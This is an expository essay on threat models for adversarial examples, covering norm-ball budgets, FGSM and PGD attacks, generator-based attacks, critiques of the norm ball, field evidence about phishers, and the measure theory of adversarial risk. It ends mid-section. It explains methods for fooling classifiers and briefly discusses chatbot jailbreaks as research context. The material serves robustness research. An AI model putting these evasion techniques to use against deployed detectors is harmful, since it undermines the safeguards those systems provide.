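# Threat Models for Adversarial Examples: Which Perturbations an Attacker Can Realise

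## What does it mean to let an attacker make any change within a bound?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. A picture of a stop sign with a faint pattern added to its pixels still looks like a stop sign to a driver, but an image classifier may label it a speed limit sign. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues trace such attacks to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2013, two groups independently found a way to compute changes that fool deep neural networks. One of them, Christian Szegedy and colleagues, introduced the name "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

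Researchers who study adversarial examples must decide in advance what the attacker may do. They usually choose a generous rule, under which the attacker may replace an input with any other input within a set distance of it.

### Classifiers, losses and threat models

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns a label. For a grey-scale image, the numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales them to run from 0 to 1. A neural network computes a probability for each possible label and picks the most probable one. A loss function measures how badly the network did, given the correct label y. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to y: about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts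 the network's parameters to lower the average loss over many examples. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes one input to raise its loss.

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For a malware detector, only one direction may matter, because criminals gain from passing off a malicious program as harmless but usually not from the reverse. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model and its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works.

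A threat model has to limit the attacker's capabilities. Without a limit, the attacker could corrupt the network's stored weights or replace the stop sign with a picture of a cat, and no classifier should be expected to output "stop sign" after either change. Most work on adversarial examples therefore chooses a distance measure and a budget ε, and lets the attacker make any change to the input that stays within that budget.

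### Three ways to measure a change

Three measures of a change's size dominate, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still lists them as the common ones. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 "norm", which isn't strictly a norm, counts how many numbers changed, regardless of how much each one moved.

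Take an image with only four pixels, of brightness 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and three ways of altering it:

| Altered image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57, 0.43, 0.47, 0.63 (every pixel moves by 0.03) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 0.56, 0.43, 0.50, 0.60 (two pixels move) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 (one pixel moves a long way) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 allows only the top row, an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 only the middle row, and an ℓ0 budget of 1 only the bottom row. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the four pixels by the weights 2, −1, 1 and −2, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. The original image scores 0.10. The altered images score −0.08, −0.01 and −0.90, so the classifier misclassifies all three, but each budget allows an attacker to use only one of them.

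The norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Under ℓ∞ it is a box, in which each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives typical values of ε for two standard test sets, 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Although the CIFAR-10 bound allows only eight steps up or down on a 256-level scale, each picture has 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 17 values the box holds about 10 to the power 3,780 different images.

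A norm ball is defined without referring directly to what people see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats it as a threat model, not a full theory of perceptual similarity. Researchers use it anyway, partly because it is convenient.

### Adversarial risk

Ordinary risk is the classifier's expected loss on inputs drawn at random from the population it will meet. Adversarial risk lets the attacker move each input first:

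R(f) = E [ sup { loss(f(x′), y) : d(x, x′) ≤ ε } ]

For an input x with correct label y, the inner part of the formula is the highest loss that the classifier suffers on any x′ within distance ε of x. ("Sup", for supremum, means the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever a maximum exists.) The formula then averages these worst cases over all the inputs that might be drawn. The expression needs some care to be well defined mathematically, but for the classifiers used in practice most authors simply write "max".

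The supremum in the formula is inside the average, so the attacker sees each input before choosing a separate change for it. The classifier f is also fixed before the attacker chooses. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes white-box attacks as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker replies. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

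If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, adversarial risk is the share of inputs whose ball contains at least one misclassified point. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 unperturbed inputs, and another 40 have a misclassified point in their balls. Its ordinary error is 5% and its adversarial error is 45%, even if almost every other point in those 40 balls gets the correct label.

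Random testing is a poor guide to the worst case because the effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker picks changes whose effects on the classifier's output add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained digit classifiers on images with random noise of up to ε added to each pixel, and then attacked them. The classifiers still got between 86% and 90% of the attacked images wrong, about as many as a network trained without noise (89.4%).

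### Attacking one input at a time

Nobody can check 10 to the power 3,780 images, so attackers search instead. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* defined the goal of the search as the smallest change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that produces a chosen label and keeps every pixel in the valid range. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact problem hard in general, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find an approximate answer.

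Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that routine with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as each pixel became brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It produces the top row of the table in the four-pixel example. For a linear classifier, this is the exact worst case in the ℓ∞ ball, because each pixel contributes to the score separately and the attacker has moved each one as far as the bound allows.

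The same example shows why small changes do so much damage. If an input has n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, the attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n. With an average weight of 1.5 and a budget of 0.03, that is 0.18 for four pixels and about 35 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, though no pixel changes by more than 0.03 in either case. In one of the 2014 experiments, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

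Deep networks aren't linear, and the direction that raises the loss at x may be the wrong one a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each round has two parts:

1. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss at the current point.
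2. If the result has left the ball, bring it back to the nearest point inside (the projection). Under ℓ∞ this is plain clipping: with a budget of 0.03, a pixel that started at 0.60 and has reached 0.64 goes back to 0.63.

The attacker usually starts the search at a random point in the ball and may repeat it from others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended in many places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find points with much higher loss than PGD does, but they acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist.

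The error measured by running an attack is a lower limit on the true adversarial error. Each success proves that a damaging point exists, but the attack may miss others. Carlini and colleagues consider the exact risk usually intractable to compute.

### Networks that generate attacks

PGD starts from scratch for each new input, so an attacker with many inputs to alter might prefer to train a network once and use it to generate the changes. This idea borrows from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) to produce realistic artificial data.

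A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an artificial sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D looks at a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. The two play the game

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

in which D gains by telling real samples from artificial ones and G gains by making that difficult. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police. In the theoretical ideal the game ends with a generator whose samples follow exactly the same distribution as the real data, and with a discriminator that answers ½ every time.

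An attack generator has a different job. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, give theirs an existing input x, its label y and some noise z, and require the output g(x, y, z) to stay within ε of x. The opponent is an ordinary classifier f:

max over g, min over f of E[loss(f(g(x, y, z)), y)]

The generator is rewarded when the classifier mislabels its output. No discriminator separates real images from fake ones, so only the distance limit keeps the output close to the original. The game is meant for an attacker who cannot inspect or query the target and must attack a stand-in, hoping that the same examples will also fool the target (a transfer attack).

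Some designs mix the two ideas. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a generator called AdvGAN to fool both the target classifier and a GAN-style discriminator, and added a penalty to the loss for changes whose ℓ2 size exceeds a chosen limit. The penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them, so it is a weaker constraint than a ball. AdvGAN is fast once trained. It produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, against 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for attacks that optimise each input at length. These times exclude training the generator.

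### Four senses of "can"

"The attacker can make any change within ε" may mean at least four things, and authors do not always say which.

Letting an attacker make any change within a bound may mean that the rules permit the change. Jordan and colleagues define a threat model this way, as a function that assigns to each input the set of images the attacker may replace it with. The set need not be a plain ball. In *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), the average change per pixel may not exceed 4/255, each pixel has its own cap, and the result must be a valid image. The method also ranks pixels by importance, but the ranking only affects which permitted change the attack prefers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing real situation where those rules apply.

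It may mean that a function exists that maps every input to its changed version. For a linear classifier with weights w and labels y of +1 or −1, the function that sends x to x − y·ε·sign(w) does as much damage as the ℓ∞ ball allows. For more complicated classifiers, usually nobody can write the function down, but proofs assume that the attacker has it. Bose and colleagues prove that it makes no difference which side of their game commits first, provided (among other conditions) that the attacker may use any measurable function within the distance limit. "Measurable" means only that the probabilities of the function's outputs are defined, so the function may jump abruptly between neighbouring inputs, and there need not be a stated way to compute it.

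A third meaning is that a particular network or algorithm will find the change. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017), who used a three-layer network, point out that a network can generate only a subset of the attacks within the bound, and that the size of this subset depends on the network's architecture. Search algorithms can also miss attacks. Some defences distort the classifier's gradients, which makes attacks that follow gradients fail, but Carlini and colleagues warn that there may be as many adversarial examples as before.

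Lastly, it may mean that somebody can make the change in the world. Much research assumes, often without saying so, that the attacker edits the classifier's input numbers directly. A person who attacks a road sign has to use stickers or paint, without knowing the angle from which a camera will see it. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed altered ballots and scanned them back in. The kinds of attack that worked best on the digital images differed from those that worked best on paper. The problem can be worse with network traffic, because Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images produce records that no real connection could generate.

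The changes a network can generate fall within the bound if its outputs obey it, but physical changes can fall outside, so the four are not nested. Anyone can tilt a photograph by a few degrees, and Jordan and colleagues note that even a small rotation, barely visible to a person, can move an image far from the original in any of these norms, and so outside the ball.

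## Why do researchers assume the attacker can pick any point in the ball?

Researchers first used the norm ball to test neural networks, without considering an attacker. Between 2013 and 2017 it became the usual description of what an attacker can do, and researchers have since defended it for several quite different reasons.

### From a smoothness test to a model of the attacker

Szegedy and colleagues tested an assumption behind many computer-vision methods, that a classifier which recognises an image should also recognise every image very close to it. They thought this reasonable because a tiny change to a photograph does not normally change what it shows. But for every image they tried, they found a near-identical one that the deep network got wrong. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made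 the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The researchers were looking for the smallest damaging change, so they measured the distance their search found rather than setting a limit beforehand.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the distance into a fixed budget, ε, and gave a reason for its size. A digital photograph usually stores brightness in 256 steps and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step. In their demonstration on photographs, ε was 0.007, which matched that smallest step. This argument covers only very small balls. For handwritten digits, they justified a budget of 0.25, or about 64 of the 256 steps, by pointing out that each pixel means little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

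Mądry and colleagues then built the ball into the goal of training. They proposed to choose the network's parameters θ by solving

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input and S is the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and averaging it gives the adversarial risk. The outer minimum is the defender's problem, which is to find the network with the lowest adversarial risk. Problems of this form belong to robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up under the worst case in a stated set. Mądry and colleagues traced them back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

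Mądry and colleagues write that S "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". The formula has no other term for the attacker's tools, knowledge or expenses. In return, the defender gets a guarantee that if the inner maximum is small, no allowed attack will fool the network, including attacks not yet invented. Earlier defenders could usually report only that a network had withstood certain known attacks. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball for S because others had already studied it as a natural choice for images, and they named fuller notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for later research. Their best networks stayed more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

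Other researchers adopted the same rules, and by 2018 well over fifty papers on defences let the attacker start from a randomly drawn input and move it anywhere within a norm ball. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls this the "standard" threat model for neural networks, but adds that its relevance to real deployments remained unclear.

### What the ball has going for it

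The oldest argument for this assumption is that it lets researchers label every point in the ball without inspecting it. If small changes never alter the true class, each point has the same correct label as the centre. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning from a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". Nobody could label all the images in even one ball by hand. Copied labels also let researchers automatically check a classifier's answers on inputs that no one has looked at.

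A norm ball also defines the allowed changes precisely. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Suppose a defender claims to withstand any change with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.5. A single damaging change of size 1.4 refutes the claim. A damaging change with an ℓ2 size of 3 doesn't refute it, even if its ℓ∞ size is small, but Carlini and colleagues would still want to know about it because it suggests that the defence is of limited use. If the rule were that a change must "look harmless", people would have to judge every attempt, and two laboratories might disagree.

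Another argument is that a guarantee for the whole ball also holds against attackers who are ignorant, short of time or unlucky, because an attacker who can make only some of the changes in the ball cannot cause a higher loss than one who can make them all. The guarantee also covers accidental changes that fall inside the ball. To show why accidents matter, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it much sooner.

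Carlini and colleagues defend the ball with a more modest claim, that a network which fails in it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. They accept that the threat model is "highly limited" and that a network which is robust in the ball may still fail against realistic attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call robustness in the ball necessary but not sufficient.

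The worst-case argument works only if everything the real attacker can do lies inside the ball, since a guarantee for the ball doesn't cover anything outside it. Carlini and colleagues' more modest argument, that failure in the ball is bad news, works only if the real attacker can reach the damaging points. It works well for someone who uploads an image file to a website, because they control every pixel and can make all the changes in the ball and many larger ones. It is weaker for malware or network traffic, where a damaging point may correspond to no working program or possible connection, so a classifier's mistake there may do no harm. Carlini and colleagues themselves observe that what matters for malware is whether the program still does its job, not whether the change is small.

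### The case that the rules describe nobody

Justin Gilmer and four co-authors, one of whom was Goodfellow, published the best-known critique of the ball in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They did not object to the mathematics. Their complaint was that papers on defences justified themselves by appeal to security and then studied an attacker who did not resemble anyone with a reason to attack. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit:

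| Action space | Must the attacker start from a given input? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: nobody can see any difference from the original | Yes | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: any change that leaves the content intact | Yes | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that would seem genuine to a person | No | An innocent-sounding voicemail that gives orders to a voice assistant |
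| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the required content or function | No | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | No | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing example shows how little subtlety may matter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they put up with cropped edges, a thick border or a camera pointed at a television. A spammer has even more freedom, since there is no original message to stay close to.

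The norm ball comes closest to modelling an attacker who must make indistinguishable perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers face that constraint, but found none. Attackers often benefit from being subtle, because they may go undetected for longer or find it easier to deny what they did. But an attacker whose subtle change fails can make an obvious one, or start from a different input.

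They then examined the examples that other researchers had used as motivation. The most common was a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making such a sign takes expertise, and it may not work on the car's actual system. Knocking the sign over is much easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works from every angle and in any light. Wind and careless drivers already knock signs over, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Carlini and colleagues, who use the road sign as an example themselves, concede in a footnote that few people would have a financial motive for the attack.

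Other examples were no more convincing. A driver might alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but the error could just lead to a human review, whereas a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat human reviewers as well. A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who checks the photograph of the cheque will reverse the transaction, perhaps sooner than with an ordinary forgery.

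Gilmer and colleagues also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier. For example, if a defence raised that rate from 5% to 12.5%, the average number of attempts would fall from 20 to 8.

### Replies to the critique

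Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, and the paper includes his dissent. In his view, the number of errors a classifier makes matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one point in the ball for each image, yet most undefended networks misclassify that point. An attacker who knows this can cause errors without relying on chance.

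He proposed to settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers appear. The paper reprints a comparison of an undefended classifier with two trained to resist attacks in an ℓ∞ ball. One of the trained classifiers was a better choice than the undefended one only if such attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other was not the best choice at any rate of attack. On this view, the ball is worth defending when enough attackers behave as researchers assume, and researchers need evidence about attackers to know whether they do.

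Researchers also have reasons other than security to study the ball. Carlini and colleagues cite the gap between people and machines as one. A classifier may beat humans on ordinary photographs but do no better than random guessing after changes that would not trouble a person. In a footnote to the critique, Goodfellow similarly called work on small perturbations useful basic research that might later bear on security. His co-authors did not object, and asked only that researchers state which purpose they have in mind.

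According to the critique, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues doubted that it would, because the most successful methods trained directly on the ball and seemed to offer little protection against other kinds of change.

### The ball and the eye

Even when an attacker must go unnoticed, a norm ball is a poor model of what people notice. It leaves out slight rotations and other barely visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Where a dark area of brightness 0.1 meets a light area of brightness 0.9, the shift changes the pixels along the edge by 0.8. That is about 25 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for small colour photographs, though few people would spot the difference.

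Enlarging the ball adds changes that anyone can see. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost untouched or badly damaged. How much people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look carefully, and a norm measures neither.

The assumption that every point in the ball keeps the original label also fails if the ball is large enough. Suppose the images are black-and-white digits, with ink at 1 and background at 0. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can fade the ink to 0.7 and raise the background to 0.3, but the digit should still be legible. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can set every pixel to 0.5 and produce a blank grey square. That square lies in the ball around every 3 and every 7, and it can't be correct to call it both, so no classifier or person could achieve zero adversarial error at that budget.

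A test by Gilmer and colleagues suggests that no radius between these extremes would fit. They took one of Mądry and colleagues' networks, which nobody had then broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke unchanged and altered the rest of the background freely. The digits stayed easy to read, but the network failed on all of them. The altered images lay so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball wide enough to include them would also have contained images of other digits. Any smaller ball would have left out these harmless-looking changes that fool the network.

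### What real attackers have been seen to do

Goodfellow's question of how often such attackers appear is hard to answer because attackers rarely explain their methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the most direct attempt in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). The team included researchers from universities, Meta and security companies. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

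They then examined the records of a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate the websites of real companies in order to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most frequently targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, and tried to work out what each attacker had done. The most common tactics were these (some pages used more than one):

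| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none of them requires a gradient. They are also evidence against the ball as a model of real attacks, because cropping a page or removing its logo changes many pixels by a large amount, well outside any perturbation budget that researchers normally use.

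Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) inferred the attackers' tactics from the finished pages and acknowledged that they could be certain only by asking the attackers. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a study of how users perceive such pages, used the same 100 examples and repeated the warning. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." How they chose the pages may also matter, because they looked only at pages that had left the detector unsure and so would have missed any attack that made it confidently wrong.

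The effort an attack takes is one reason to think that the pattern is real. At Facebook, a spammer who wants to post a banned image must get past checks on automated activity, account access and account behaviour before a classifier examines the image. The automation check blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on, and spammers who fail are not normally told which layer stopped them. They may do better by finding a more convincing account than by refining their changes to the image.

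A 2021 contest gave some idea of how much labour evasion takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same in a browser but received a low phishing score from each of seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team, with 320 queries, consisted of two professional scientists who submitted their last entry on day 42, whereas the team with 608 queries was one person who finished on day 12. The winners had waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their effort. Even so, Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that counting queries leaves out time and expertise, which may be the main resources an attacker uses. The set S does not account for resources of any kind.

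Reported attacks on real systems do not always come from real attackers either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

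*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a reply to this argument. The study attacked the detector using gradients to decide which parts of a file to change. It suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best one each time. If so, the absence of gradients from real attacks is weak evidence of how much damage a determined attacker could do. However, the suggestion concerns how attackers search, and does not show that they would stay within a small distance of the original.

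The evidence has changed little since 2022. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders on computer networks, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no confirmed case of an intruder using gradients. It describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks. This view also supports the paper's own proposal to do without resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks.

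### The debate after language models

Much of the field has since turned to large language models, for which there is no obvious ball. Rando and colleagues explain why by comparing altered images with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content its developers have tried to block. The right label for an image depends on the image, so the altered version has to stay close to the original, and researchers adopted norms as a rough way to ensure that. A jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any original, because instructions for making a bomb are unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers nearly always let the attacker write anything.

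This is the more realistic attacker that critics of the ball had asked for, but Rando and colleagues think that research is harder without a bound. Researchers struggle to say which attacks should count, to search for the worst one or to compare two defences. They also present the opposing view that everyone knew the ball was a simplification. On this view, researchers could have invented a similar one for chatbots, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, but they chose to work on the real problem instead, which makes progress slower.

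Rando and colleagues answer that robustness in the ball remains an open problem after a decade of work, and that a field that cannot solve a carefully limited problem has little hope of solving an unlimited one. That answer is strongest if the two problems are difficult for the same reasons. If methods that work in the ball do not carry over to other attacks, as Gilmer and colleagues suspected, success in the ball might not have helped much with chatbots. Both groups agree that researchers should say whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand how models behave, and that readers should judge the work accordingly.

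Some researchers have kept the ball and changed its shape. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, the caps on single pixels are typically around 12/255, three times the permitted average, so an attacker who changes each pixel by its full cap will exhaust the budget after altering roughly a third of the image. The idea of combining a shared budget with individual limits dates from at least 2019. This combination could describe an attacker whose tools work better on some parts of an object than on others, but the caps in these experiments are random numbers. Basing them on a real tool would require measuring what a particular printer, camera or program can change.

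## Is an attacker with complete freedom mathematically well defined?

An attacker with complete freedom may be unrealistic but still a useful idealisation, if it is mathematically well defined. Adversarial risk is an average of worst cases, and for some classifiers that average may not exist. Theorists have found several ways around this problem, and it does not affect ordinary neural networks. They have also had to choose how to define an attack, which could be a rule that moves each input to one new point, a rule that involves chance, or a new distribution of inputs that replaces the original. The choice usually makes no difference when the attacker knows the classifier, but it can matter when the attacker has to commit to an attack first.

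### Sets that have no probability

Suppose a classifier has two labels, 0 and 1, and let A be the region in which it outputs 1. An input whose correct label is 0 is attackable if some point of A lies within ε of it. This means the input lies in A⊕ε, the union of the balls of radius ε around every point of A. The classifier's adversarial error on class 0 is the probability that an input from that class falls in A⊕ε.

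Not every set has a probability. The usual theory assigns probabilities to the Borel sets, which are simple sets such as boxes and every set built from them by taking complements and unions of sequences of sets. Practically any region that someone would write down is a Borel set. But A⊕ε is the union of the balls centred at the points of A, and a region usually has too many points to list in a sequence, so A⊕ε may fail to be a Borel set even if A is one.

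Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that the set of attackable inputs can fail to be a Borel set at any budget ε above zero. They start from the known fact that a flat square can contain a Borel set S whose projection onto one side is not a Borel set. They then bend the square into half a cylinder of radius ε and let the bent copy of S be the region A. Each point of the cylinder is exactly ε from the nearest point on the axis and further than ε from every other point on it. A point on the axis is therefore attackable exactly when the bent copy of S has a point at the same position along the cylinder. The attackable points on the axis form a copy of the projection of S, so the set of attackable inputs is not a Borel set.

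Although nobody would train such a classifier, the example matters because theorems about "all classifiers" include it. Pydi and Jog report that neglecting the issue has led to incorrect proofs and insufficient assumptions in some theoretical work.

### Two kinds of repair

One solution is to assign probabilities to more sets. If a set lies between two Borel sets that have the same probability, it is natural to give it that probability too. A set is called universally measurable if, for every distribution, it lies between two such Borel sets. Pydi and Jog prove that A⊕ε is universally measurable if A is a Borel set, so the adversarial risk is then well defined.

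For inputs that are lists of numbers, Pydi and Jog need an even weaker assumption, that A has a well-defined volume (is Lebesgue measurable). Only the outer edge of A⊕ε, where points are exactly ε from A, could prevent A⊕ε from having a well-defined volume too, and they show that this edge has zero volume. The argument depends on the shape of the ball, because adding two arbitrary sets with well-defined volumes can produce a set without one.

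Some authors avoid the question by always including the whole edge, which makes the enlarged region a closed set. This gives the attacker slightly too much power. For example, if A is the set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1, the closed region counts −ε as attackable, even though every number in A is more than ε away from it. The error disappears if the inputs have a density, because the edge has no volume and therefore has probability zero.

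The other repair is to consider only well-behaved classifiers. Pydi and Jog had shown in earlier work that no difficulty arises if A is open or closed. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the loss to be upper semi-continuous in the input, which means that wherever the loss jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump. Suppose that a pixel starts at 0.60, the budget is 0.03, and the loss rises towards 2 as the pixel approaches 0.63 but drops to 0 at 0.63 itself. The attacker can get as close to 2 as they like without reaching it. Upper semi-continuity rules out such cases, so every ball contains a point where the loss is highest, and "sup" can be replaced by "max".

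The condition is easy to meet. In Meunier and colleagues' two-class setting, the sign of the classifier's score gives the label, and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is then upper semi-continuous for any neural network with continuous activation functions (the functions applied at each unit), so the adversarial risk of such networks is well defined.

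Later papers use both approaches. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) works with universally measurable functions, for which the worst case over each ball is also universally measurable. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), which studies how many examples a learner needs to become robust, still explicitly assumes that the worst case is measurable.

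### Four formal attackers

Even when the risk is well defined, "the attacker may choose any point in the ball" does not specify what the attacker's choice consists of. Pydi and Jog compare four definitions from the literature, all of which let the attacker see the correct label but not change it.

| Attacker | What the attacker chooses |
|---|---|
| Pointwise supremum | The worst point in each ball, with no requirement that the choices form a usable function |
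| Measurable map | One function per label, which sends every input to a single point within ε |
| Markov kernel | One random rule per label, which gives each input its own probabilities of moving to various points within ε |
| Distribution | A new population of inputs for each label, within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the old population |

The ∞-Wasserstein distance between two populations is the longest move needed to turn one into the other. Informally, two populations are within ε of each other if one can be turned into the other by moving each point by at most ε (Frank, 2025, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*). The set of all populations within ε of a given population is the ∞-Wasserstein ball around it.

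More familiar Wasserstein distances instead limit an average of how far inputs move. With an average budget of ε, an attacker could move 1% of the inputs by 50ε and leave the others alone, since the average move would be only 0.5ε. The ∞-Wasserstein limit forbids this attack because it allows no input to move further than ε. Meunier and colleagues therefore reject average limits as a description of the usual attacker.

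For any given classifier, the risks from three of the attackers come in a fixed order:

risk from maps ≤ risk from kernels ≤ risk from distributions

A map is a deterministic kernel, so an attacker using kernels can do at least as much damage as one using maps. Applying a kernel to a population produces one within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original, so the distribution attacker can do anything the kernel attacker can. The pointwise supremum is an upper bound for all three attackers, because no permitted move can cause a higher loss than the supremum over the ball.

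Pydi and Jog give conditions under which these risks are equal, using the larger family of measurable sets:

| Classifier or loss | Attackers that cause equal risk |
|---|---|
| 0–1 loss, two classes, A any Borel set | All four |
| Any upper semi-continuous loss | All four |
| Any upper semi-analytic loss (a weaker condition, which every Borel measurable loss meets) | Pointwise supremum and distribution |

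### Choosing one point from every ball

The hard part of proving that all four are equal is turning the pointwise supremum into a map. The ball around an input may contain many damaging points, and the map must send the input to just one of them. This is trivial for 10,000 test images, because any choice of points from finitely many balls gives a measurable function. With infinitely many possible inputs, arbitrary choices might produce a function so irregular that the probabilities of its outputs are undefined.

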